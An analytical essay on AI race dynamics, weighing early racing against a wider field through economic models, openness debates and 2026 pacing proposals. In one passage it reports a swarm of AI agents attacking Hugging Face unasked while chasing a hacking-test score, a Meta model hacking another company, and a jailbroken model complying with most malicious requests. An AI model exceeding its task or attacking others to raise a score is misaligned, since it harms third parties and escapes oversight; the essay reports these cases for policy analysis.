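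Competition may not have been the only reason Anthropic dropped its core safety promise. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, report that the American defence secretary threatened that same week to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company rolled back some safeguards, though they found no clear link between the threat and the decision. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strongest security measures in its old plan were more than any company could achieve alone.

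The change weakened Anthropic's promises about the future, but Williams and Freund point out that the company kept its existing protections and began publishing regular reports on its models' risks. They had doubted that the company would ever pause under the old policy. The episode is good evidence that rivals influence what companies promise, but it doesn't show that accidents became more likely.

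Anthropic's remaining commitments closely resemble the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If Anthropic develops an AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It has not promised to delay in a close race against careless rivals, though it says it would strongly consider pausing.

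At the end of November 2026, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It also delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). As a trial, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. A few hours later, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry.

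The lead in AI changes so often that a company could lose first place by delaying six weeks. If Anthropic was level with its rivals, its decision to delay is evidence that a close race doesn't always force companies to hurry. But unreleased AI systems may have given it a larger lead than outsiders could see, in which case the delay is what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict.

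## Is it safer to race early or to let the field widen?

Racing early is safer only if it keeps later competitors out and having fewer competitors leads developers to take more care. The argument for racing early assumes that early versions of a technology can do little harm, that a lead discourages entrants, that developers with fewer rivals face less pressure once the technology becomes dangerous, and that the leader will use its lead to work on safety.

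### Early systems are less dangerous

Developers can usually correct mistakes made with a weak system. Extra time may also be less useful while systems are weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI development in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about later dangers. Amodei thinks a year or two gained now and spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. This supports the idea that moving fast early sacrifices little safety, though it doesn't show that developers should sprint.

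But a sprint also makes the dangerous period start sooner, when safety researchers have had less time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh assume that safety knowledge advances at a steady pace and that the risk depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of it. If that system is a year of full-speed research ahead, and safety advances at half that speed, the leader has to pause for two years before the risk is gone. A disaster can still happen during the pause, because the existing system remains in use.

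A sprint would also bring some safety research forward, because researchers need capable systems to study. That would recover part of the lost time, but it wouldn't speed up changes to laws and institutions.

Developers may also fail to notice when the early period is over. In mid-2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of hacking skills. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. A developer that planned to slow down once its systems became dangerous might get very little warning.

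### A lead keeps others out

Know-how has spread quickly in AI, so a lead may not deter rivals for long. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that open-weight models match closed ones on several valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models. Chinese governments also help developers with investment funds and vouchers for computing power. A company with such support may enter a race it would otherwise avoid.

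Hadshar and Davidson (2024) point out in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that faster American development might reduce racing by widening the lead, or might prompt China to speed up and cancel the gain. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, an American sprint meant to deter China could instead push it to race.

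A defender of racing early can reply that the leader only has to keep rivals far enough behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The leaders also have an advantage in funding and customers. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60 percent of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026. Many users also keep paying several times the price of an open model because switching is costly.

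The evidence on computing power is the most convincing, but the advantage in computing power comes largely from chip makers and export controls. The United States could keep the controls without racing early.

### Fewer rivals mean less pressure

A larger field is more likely to include a careless developer. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of holding back when its system seems dangerous, and they decide independently, two developers both hold back 81 percent of the time, but five all hold back only 59 percent. A larger field can also make agreement harder, because two developers form only one pair of rivals who might distrust each other, while five form ten.

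However, the distance between the leaders may matter more than the number of competitors, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A sprint that ends with two equal rivals might do little to reduce the pressure. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes the frontier in September 2026 as dominated by two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are each other's main rivals.

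Two hostile states may be more dangerous than five companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes several ways a race could lead to war. States might let AI make more military decisions, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. Both sides might expect to win, because AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal. A state might also strike first if it feared that a rival's AI could soon find its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat attempts to find the submarines, but a mistaken fear could still start a war.

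Anthropic expects a large American lead to make safety talks with China more productive. That is plausible if China fears being left behind and wants a settlement. But a follower has a reason to reject any agreement that would keep it in second place.

### The leader spends its lead on safety

A leader can also use its lead to earn more money or get further ahead, and its government may force it to. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China. If a government considers every month of a lead essential for security, the leader cannot use any of that time for safety.

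Fudenberg and Koh show that self-interest can still make a leader pause. In their model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When both firms race, their profits grow at a rate *k*. When both advance only as fast as safety research, at a fraction *g* of full speed, their profits grow at *gk*. If the hazard rate of disaster, λ, is the same however far the frontier is ahead of safety, both firms do better by advancing at the speed of safety when

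λ > (1 − g)k

If profits grow 10 percent a year and safety research runs at half speed, a careful equilibrium requires a hazard rate above 5 percent a year. Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to, and racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard rate is higher still. In the careful equilibrium, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up.

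The firms in this model consider only their own profits, so they would accept risks that the rest of the world would not. But real developers have paused without a secure lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's delays in November came after the public lead had changed hands every few weeks. A developer with a long lead may lose less by being cautious, but these cases suggest that a bad enough scare can prompt some caution even without one.

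### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A technology passes through an early period and a later, more dangerous one, and a catastrophe can happen in either. Sprinting in the early period carries a 4 percent risk of catastrophe, while starting at a measured pace carries a 1 percent risk. In the later period, each competitor adds 2 percentage points of risk.

If the sprint keeps the field at two competitors, the later risk is 4 percent and the chance of surviving both periods is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.2 percent. A measured start that ends with five competitors gives 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1 percent, so the sprint is safer by about three percentage points. But if know-how spreads anyway and the sprint also ends with five competitors, the chance of survival falls to 0.96 × 0.90, or 86.4 percent.

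If *p* is the probability that the sprint keeps the field at two, it pays when

92.2p + 86.4(1 − p) > 89.1

This requires *p* to be above about 47 percent. The table shows how the break-even probability changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Sprint, two competitors | Sprint, five competitors | Measured start, five competitors | Deterrence must work with a probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
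| As above | 92.2% | 86.4% | 89.1% | 47% |
| Early risk of a sprint is 2% | 94.1% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 15% |
| Early risk of a sprint is 7% | 89.3% | 83.7% | 89.1% | 97% |
| Each competitor adds 4 points of later risk | 88.3% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 21% |
| Each competitor adds 2.5 points after a sprint, because safety research had less time | 91.2% | 84.0% | 89.1% | 71% |
| Later risk is 10%, whatever the number of competitors | 86.4% | 86.4% | 89.1% | The sprint never pays |

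In the last row, the sprint adds three points of early risk without reducing later risk. This could happen if later risk depends on how close the top two competitors are, or on how far the frontier is ahead of safety. Even if a sprint were certain to keep the field at two, it would lower total risk only if each competitor added more than about 1 point of later risk.

The example also assumes that a measured start always leads to a wide field. Training costs might keep most entrants out whatever the leaders do, as in blockaded entry. If a measured start had a 30 percent chance of ending with two competitors, a sprint would need a 78 percent chance of the same result to break even. A supporter of sprinting therefore has to show that the sprint itself would keep the field small.

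### The costs of lasting concentration

So far the example has counted only survival. A sprint that is certain to keep the field at two gives a 92.2 percent chance of survival, compared with 89.1 percent if the field widens to five. But sprinting is no longer the better choice if a surviving world with two competitors is more than 3.3 percent worse than one with five.

Higher prices are the most familiar drawback of having few competitors. In the market from the entry examples, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. If the firms choose their output at the same time, a monopolist charges 55, two firms charge 40 and five charge 25. Customers' total gain is 1,800 with two firms and about 2,810 with five. But a new competitor doesn't always bring prices down. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* found that Kimi K3 offered no clear saving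 over other frontier models after accounting for its speed and the length of its answers.

Concentration can also weaken the incentive to innovate, as Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962. Suppose an invention reduces the unit cost in the same market from 10 to zero. A monopolist's profit would rise from 2,025 to 2,500, a gain of 475. In a competitive market, every firm sells at 10 and makes no profit. An inventor with sole rights could charge slightly less than 10, sell about 90 units and earn about 900. The monopolist gains less because most of its new profit replaces profit it already had, as in Reinganum's argument. Its incentive is stronger if a rival might get the invention instead.

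Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that firms need some monopoly power to make innovation pay. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors (2005) found that in British industries between 1973 and 1994, firms patented more as competition increased, but only up to a point, after which they patented less. They explain that rivals with similar technology innovate to escape competition, while a firm that is behind has less reason to catch up if competition will quickly take away its profit. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. Reducing the field from five competitors to two could therefore speed up innovation or slow it down, and in a race towards a dangerous capability a slowdown might be welcome.

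The value of political power is harder to estimate. *AGI and World Government*, by the research group Forethought, describes an extreme case in which AI suddenly begins to improve itself very quickly. The first project to build artificial general intelligence could then decide what happens next for the whole world. It might share its power, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects would ease much of this concern, though even three would hold a lot of power and might collude.

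Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, fears a more gradual change. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he warns that a company controlling access to the most advanced AI may begin to see itself as the technology's governor, even if thoughtful people run it.

The leader's government could also gain military power. Anthropic expects a state that controls a new model to start using the model's military capabilities within weeks. Anthropic cites this as a reason to oppose a Chinese lead, but people in other countries could worry about an American lead for the same reason.

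Concentration also exposes everyone to a few developers' mistakes. If two companies each supplied half the AI in hospitals and banks, a hidden flaw in one company's model could affect half of those institutions at once. A wide field doesn't necessarily solve this, because many developers start from the same model. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to an updated version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

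### The costs of a wide field

The risk of misuse depends on how many people can use a dangerous system. Suppose each person or group with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster with it. With five users, the yearly risk is 0.5 percent. With 1,000, it is 63 percent. Two developers that publish their weights could enable more misuse than five that keep theirs private, so counting developers is a poor way to estimate this risk.

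Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards, which may be weak to begin with. Anthropic cites CAISI's finding that one version of DeepSeek R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* that wide access would make the world safer. He writes that a single person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost any system, but that if everybody had those skills, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses. Police and armies would also have more computing power than criminals, so they could get more out of the same models.

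Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for software than for biology. A company can send a software patch to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. He acknowledges that there are few precedents for judging the biological risk, but notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. Better AI could change that if people were held back by a lack of skill rather than a lack of motive.

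*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. That incident and the attack on Hugging Face both involved large, well-funded developers, so limiting AI to a few developers would not have prevented them. But smaller developers with fewer safety staff might do worse.

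Many AI systems might also interact in ways that nobody intended. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes, though they soon recovered.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness gives the fullest early statement of this trade-off. It deals with publishing science and code, which widens the field by spreading know-how. Bostrom distinguishes the control problem, which is how to build AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good.

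Openness makes the control problem harder. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are near the frontier. A developer that needed six more months to build and test its safeguards might then have to give up its lead. Safeguards may also reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a large lead could accept.

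Openness has mixed effects on the political problem. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits for itself, which was one reason Elon Musk gave for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom thinks it also reduces the chance of a *singleton*, a world order, whether democratic or dictatorial, that can make decisions at the highest level and solve global coordination problems. Without a singleton, a technology that made attack much easier than defence could be disastrous. Bostrom's example is an engineered microbe that is cheap to make but very expensive to protect against. The more independent groups are able to make such a microbe, the more likely one of them is to release it.

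Openness can help small groups or large ones, depending on what is scarce. If computing power is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms favours whoever can afford the most chips. If ideas are the bottleneck, it helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which building an AI requires *k* key ideas. If a lone researcher has a probability *p* of finding each idea in time and a larger group has a probability *q*, the group is

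(q / p)ᵏ

times as likely to succeed. Suppose *p* is 10 percent. Ten researchers working together would then find each idea with a probability of about 65 percent. If they all work in secret and five ideas are missing, the group is about 11,700 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If others have published four of the ideas, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

Bostrom tentatively concluded that closer competition would, on balance, increase long-term existential risk. The answer might differ for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because a more open race could bring the benefits sooner and spread them more widely. In either case, Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans.

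The harm from openness also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it is far off, know-how published today would have spread by then anyway, so openness now does little to make the final race closer. The same reasoning counts against an early sprint, because a lead based on know-how would erode before the final race. A developer could start open and become secretive later, but then nobody could rely on it to share the benefits.

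In *Clopen AI*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) rejected both complete openness and complete secrecy. Krakovna considered papers and data relatively safe to share because it is hard to rebuild a system from them. Developers could also publish the code that defines an AI's goals but withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them, so that outsiders could check the goals without being able to run the system.

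### Why followers publish their models

Bostrom asked whether openness is desirable, while Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, study when a developer would choose it. They assume that each team cares about its position relative to its best rival. A team that publishes its model gains from outside improvements and a better reputation, but its rivals can also learn from the model. It publishes if its own gain exceeds the resulting gain in its best rival's position.

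Take three teams with 100, 97 and 80 points of progress. The last team gains 5 by publishing, while the leader learns little from a weaker model and gains 1, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. If the leader publishes, it also gains 5, but the second team gains 9 and overtakes it by 106 to 105. The leader therefore keeps its model closed and the last team opens its own. (With many teams, it can be computationally very hard to find out whether any stable combination of open and closed models exists. If teams can publish part of a model, a stable outcome always exists.)

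The prediction fits much of developers' recent behavior. Chinese developers trail the frontier and publish many of their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best ones closed. Meta published its Llama models until 2025, then kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026. In August it said it was releasing the weights of a smaller model and would soon release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, such changes can come only from shifts in Meta's position or in what it gains by publishing, and nobody has measured those gains.

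A sprint could therefore encourage the spread of know-how that it needs to prevent. As the leader gets further ahead, it learns less from its followers' models, so the followers have less reason to keep those models secret. The models they publish then help other entrants. The analysis leaves out accidents and misuse and treats all scientific progress as good, so it can't be used to judge whether this extra openness is desirable.

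Leaders can also use openness to keep customers. Xu and colleagues model a leading AI developer that chooses a price and a degree of openness before a rival appears. Its customer is a company that adapts the developer's model for its own product. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, but it makes switching to the rival easier later. The customer also gains experience with the leader's model that is less useful with another.

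When this experience matters little, the leader charges a high price, opens its model fully and accepts that the customer will leave. When it matters more, the leader restricts openness to keep the customer. When it matters a great deal, the leader lowers its price and becomes more open again, so that the customer uses the model heavily and gets locked in. A leader that publishes more may therefore be keeping its advantage.

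### Who holds each position

Trump has made the simplest case for racing, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Neither argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety.

Anthropic comes closer to the full argument, because it wants a long American lead partly to make safety easier. But Amodei now also wants to slow frontier AI development. His proposal asks developers in democratic countries to coordinate first and other governments to join later, if possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want China to overtake during a slowdown, and that he supports limits on chip exports and distillation. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google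 DeepMind have backed the idea of pacing, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support it. Altman also lists excessive concentration of power and loss of control among the main risks of AI.

Zuckerberg, Konwinski and the investor Ben Horowitz want a wide field. Horowitz argues in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition. He and the writer Cory Doctorow have warned that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established companies. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* similarly called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

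Some researchers reject both a race and a single dominant project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* urges the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose merging Western development into one project because it would concentrate power, though they think the overall effect is very unclear.

Most of the companies' positions suit their business interests. Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from rules that held back their followers, Meta could gain customers and outside improvements by publishing its models, and Horowitz's firm invests in start-ups that would struggle to compete with a few dominant laboratories.

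## Which policies change the balance between accident risk and concentration?

Many policies that reduce accidents also leave fewer competitors, because the easiest ways to take pressure off a leader are to slow its followers and keep newcomers out. Policies that make winning less valuable or let rivals see what the others are doing can avoid some of this trade-off. It helps to compare policies by whether they widen the lead, make entry harder, and give developers more reason to take care.

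### Slowing the spread of know-how

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. It has since loosened them for some chips. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case the next month. People still disagree about how strict the controls should be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, urged the government in November not to loosen them.

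The controls have made chips scarcer in China, but it is hard to say what they delayed. In January 2026 Amodei said China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but he was arguing for keeping the controls and did not measure their effect. A lack of good chips does seem to have delayed one model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its release after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. But Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use those chips, so the American controls were not the only cause.

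The effect on the lag in capability is even less clear. The first controls came weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is almost no earlier period to compare with. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier ever since. Without the controls, they might have caught up, or they might have been just as far behind because American companies have more money. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to fit within the 2022 limits, so the early controls were weaker than they looked.

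Chip controls and security against theft both tend to widen the lead, which lets the leader take more care but may tempt a hostile follower to take bigger risks. Chip controls also encourage entry elsewhere in the supply chain, because Chinese developers that can't buy enough Nvidia chips become customers for Huawei.

Secrecy can protect a lead without government help, but its effects depend on what the developer hides. A developer can guard a model's weights and still disclose how capable the model is, which keeps a dangerous system away from thieves and lets rivals judge the race accurately. If the developer also hides the model's capabilities, rivals have to guess, and they may race against a lead that doesn't exist, as the United States did when it feared a German bomb.

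### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

A leader can also offer knowledge to followers in exchange for giving up dangerous research. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled such a pact between two states. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. One discovery will eventually bring a transformative technology, but nobody knows which. The first state to get the technology receives a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

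Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both race from then on. The follower keeps gaining knowledge but gives up its chance of winning. The leader is sure to win but has to share knowledge it could have kept. The expected number of accidents per period halves because only one state is experimenting.

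In Stafford and Trager's worked case, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and one discovery in ten brings the transformative technology. A state working alone would therefore need 25 periods on average. Winning is worth 1 in every later period, and losing costs 4. Whether the pact holds depends on how many discoveries the leader is ahead:

- With a gap of one, the follower breaks the pact, because it has a good chance of overtaking.
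- With a gap of two, both states keep the pact.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader breaks the pact, because the follower is no longer enough of a threat to be worth paying.

Lowering the stakes can make agreement harder. If losing costs 1 instead of 4, the follower would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would no longer fear a race enough to share anything. A wide gap is not an obstacle in every case. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant follower gives up even without a pact. If the follower's accidents would be very damaging, the leader may share its discoveries however far ahead it is.

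Paying the follower in cash often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. While the follower did no research, the gap would grow until it could no longer catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. The follower can foresee this and would start racing before that point, but the leader can foresee that too, so the deal unravels. If the leader made a single large payment instead, the follower could take the money and continue its research. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to restart the race if the leader cheats. Letting a follower use the leader's AI models without learning how they work might have the same weakness as cash, because the follower would still fall behind in know-how.

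A pact can survive without good monitoring. Even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research, the follower sometimes keeps its promise, either because the transformative technology is far off or because an accident would be very costly and expose the research. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over discoveries on a fixed schedule. Such a deal may collapse through bad luck, because the follower can't tell whether a leader that has shared nothing new for a long time has found nothing or is cheating.

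The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology after non-nuclear states objected to their first draft. The evidence on whether this bargain worked is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian help were more likely to seek a bomb, though one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

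The pact reduces accidents by guaranteeing the leader's victory, so it does nothing to prevent concentration. It also binds only two states, so a third could ignore it, and each discovery the leader shares might leak to others. The width of the workable gap is also unclear in practice, since nobody knows how many months of AI progress would correspond to two discoveries in the model.

### Making victory worth less

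In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, when teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. Enmity falls if the winner gives part of the prize to causes the losers also value.

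Suppose each firm pledges a share *p* of the prize. Let *d* measure how a firm regards the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Enmity *e* then falls to

e × (1 − p) / (1 − pd)

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.44 and safety rises to 0.9, so the chance of disaster drops from 50 to 10 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81, even though it will give away half the prize, and the follower's rises from 0.1 to 0.45. With a pledge of 56 percent, the leader would choose complete safety.

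Firms can gain the most from the clause when the race is dangerous. If the leader would be completely safe anyway, the clause only costs it money. Bova and colleagues also found that firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead would seldom want to leave once they find out. In the example, a leader with a safety level of 0.5 could gain from a suitable clause if it considered the donation no more than two-thirds as bad as a disaster.

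The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single newcomer that doesn't sign could undermine it. A winner might also become powerful enough to break its promise. In the closest real case, OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, with a limit of 100 times the investment for the first investors. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

A windfall clause shares the winner's profits but leaves the winner in control of the technology. It could even reduce the number of competitors, because a smaller prize attracts fewer entrants and makes rivals more likely to quit when they fall slightly behind. It suits companies better than hostile states, which fear being dominated more than missing out on profits.

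### Stopping when a rival stops

Developers could also agree to slow down, but each needs to know that the others are slowing too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Further development can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm. The risk ends once both firms have stopped.

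If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier stops between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper limit is where each of two level firms would stop even if it could advance while its rival stood still. Neither firm goes past the upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

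In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's profit grows by 30 percent a year because its technology improves. When the firms are level, it would grow by another 50 percent a year for a firm that moved ahead and took customers from its rival. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40 percent a year. (These are continuous rates, and the year is only an illustrative unit.) The upper limit is the time at which the hazard rate has caught up with the gain in profit:

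ln((0.3 + 0.5) / 0.2) / 0.4 = 3.5 years

The lower limit is about 1.9 years. If customers never switched, both limits would be about one year, and the chance of disaster before the firms stop would be 22 percent. When they do switch, the chance is 44 percent at the lower limit and 78 percent at the upper one. Perfect visibility guarantees that the race will end, but it may end very late. A policy that made it less profitable to take a rival's customers would end the race sooner.

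When news travels slowly, the firms may never stop. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on unaware, and the danger continues in the meantime. In a simpler version with a constant hazard rate λ, let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *r* the discount rate. Racing forever is stable if the average time a rival takes to notice a stop is longer than

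(λ − α + β) / (rα)

Fudenberg and Koh's numbers (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1) give a critical delay of 15 years. It is this long because the technology in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of stopping together is very valuable. Outcomes in which both firms stop also remain possible. If λ were barely above 0.5, the critical delay would be about five years. With fast enough detection, the firms always stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they go somewhat past the upper limit. As the delay shrinks, this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

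The outcome depends on trust as well as visibility. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop. With very little trust, the firms race until disaster. With a moderate amount, they may either race or stop together on an agreed date. With more trust, one firm is willing to stop first and wait for the other to notice.

Faster detection can undermine an agreement to stop on a set date, because each firm is tempted to carry on until it sees the other stop, and it loses little by waiting if the news comes quickly. In the same example, suppose each firm gives its rival only an 8 percent chance of being rational. The firms can stop on an agreed date if detection takes more than about 28 months on average, and one of them can stop first if it takes less than about seven months. Neither arrangement works between those two limits. Partial transparency could therefore be worse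 than none, at least when rivals trust each other very little.

### Racing or pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and restart, and the danger lasts as long as capability is ahead of safety research. The minimum hazard rate for careful development, given earlier, is the lower of two cutoffs. With a constant hazard rate and safety advancing at a fraction *g* of full speed, the stable outcomes are:

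- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms always race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 20 percent, and safety research runs at half speed. The cutoffs are then 5 percent a year, as in the earlier example, and 15 percent. Between these cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

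Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If the research ran at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 6 percent.

Pacing is harder when firms can hide their models. A firm that secretly races for six months while its rival paces at half speed gains a three-month lead before anyone finds out. For the example above, with a discount rate of 15 percent, the paper's formula gives the longest delay between building and deploying a model at which pacing can still be sustained.

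| Yearly hazard rate when capability is ahead of safety | Stable outcomes if rivals see everything | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | Pacing is never stable |
| 5.5% | Racing or pacing | 6 months |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 12 months |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | 5.8 years |
| 16% | Pacing | Any delay |

Developers that keep models internal for longer therefore make an agreement harder to sustain at moderate levels of danger. Outside inspectors who reported on internal models would shorten the delay, but they couldn't guarantee restraint, because racing is also a stable outcome at most of these hazard rates.

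The model does not support companies' hopes of slowing down and staying ahead, because its leader waits for the follower to catch up. The model also has only two firms. In reality, a pause would give others time to reach the frontier, and an agreement between two leaders might soon have to include five firms.

### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei's September essay took up a phrase from the open letter on pacing, which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed in July 2026. Amodei uses pacing to mean taking enough time to make each AI model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not halting training. His plan begins with evaluators inside each company who have much the same access as employees. This would reduce the secrecy that makes pacing difficult in the model of the race, and Anthropic committed to it immediately.

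OpenAI said it would do the same, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Musk suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Such reviews could catch dangerous faults, but each company would also see what its rivals were about to sell.

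At first nobody slowed down. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of the companies had named a model it would delay, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that month. Anthropic's delays in November were more concrete. Amodei's second essay also proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and pacing of the frontier.

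Critics replied that the companies asking for rules would benefit from them. Vance, the American vice president, called the request "a bit of a Trojan horse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that new firms could not bear the burdens that Anthropic could. It also questioned the evaluators' independence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

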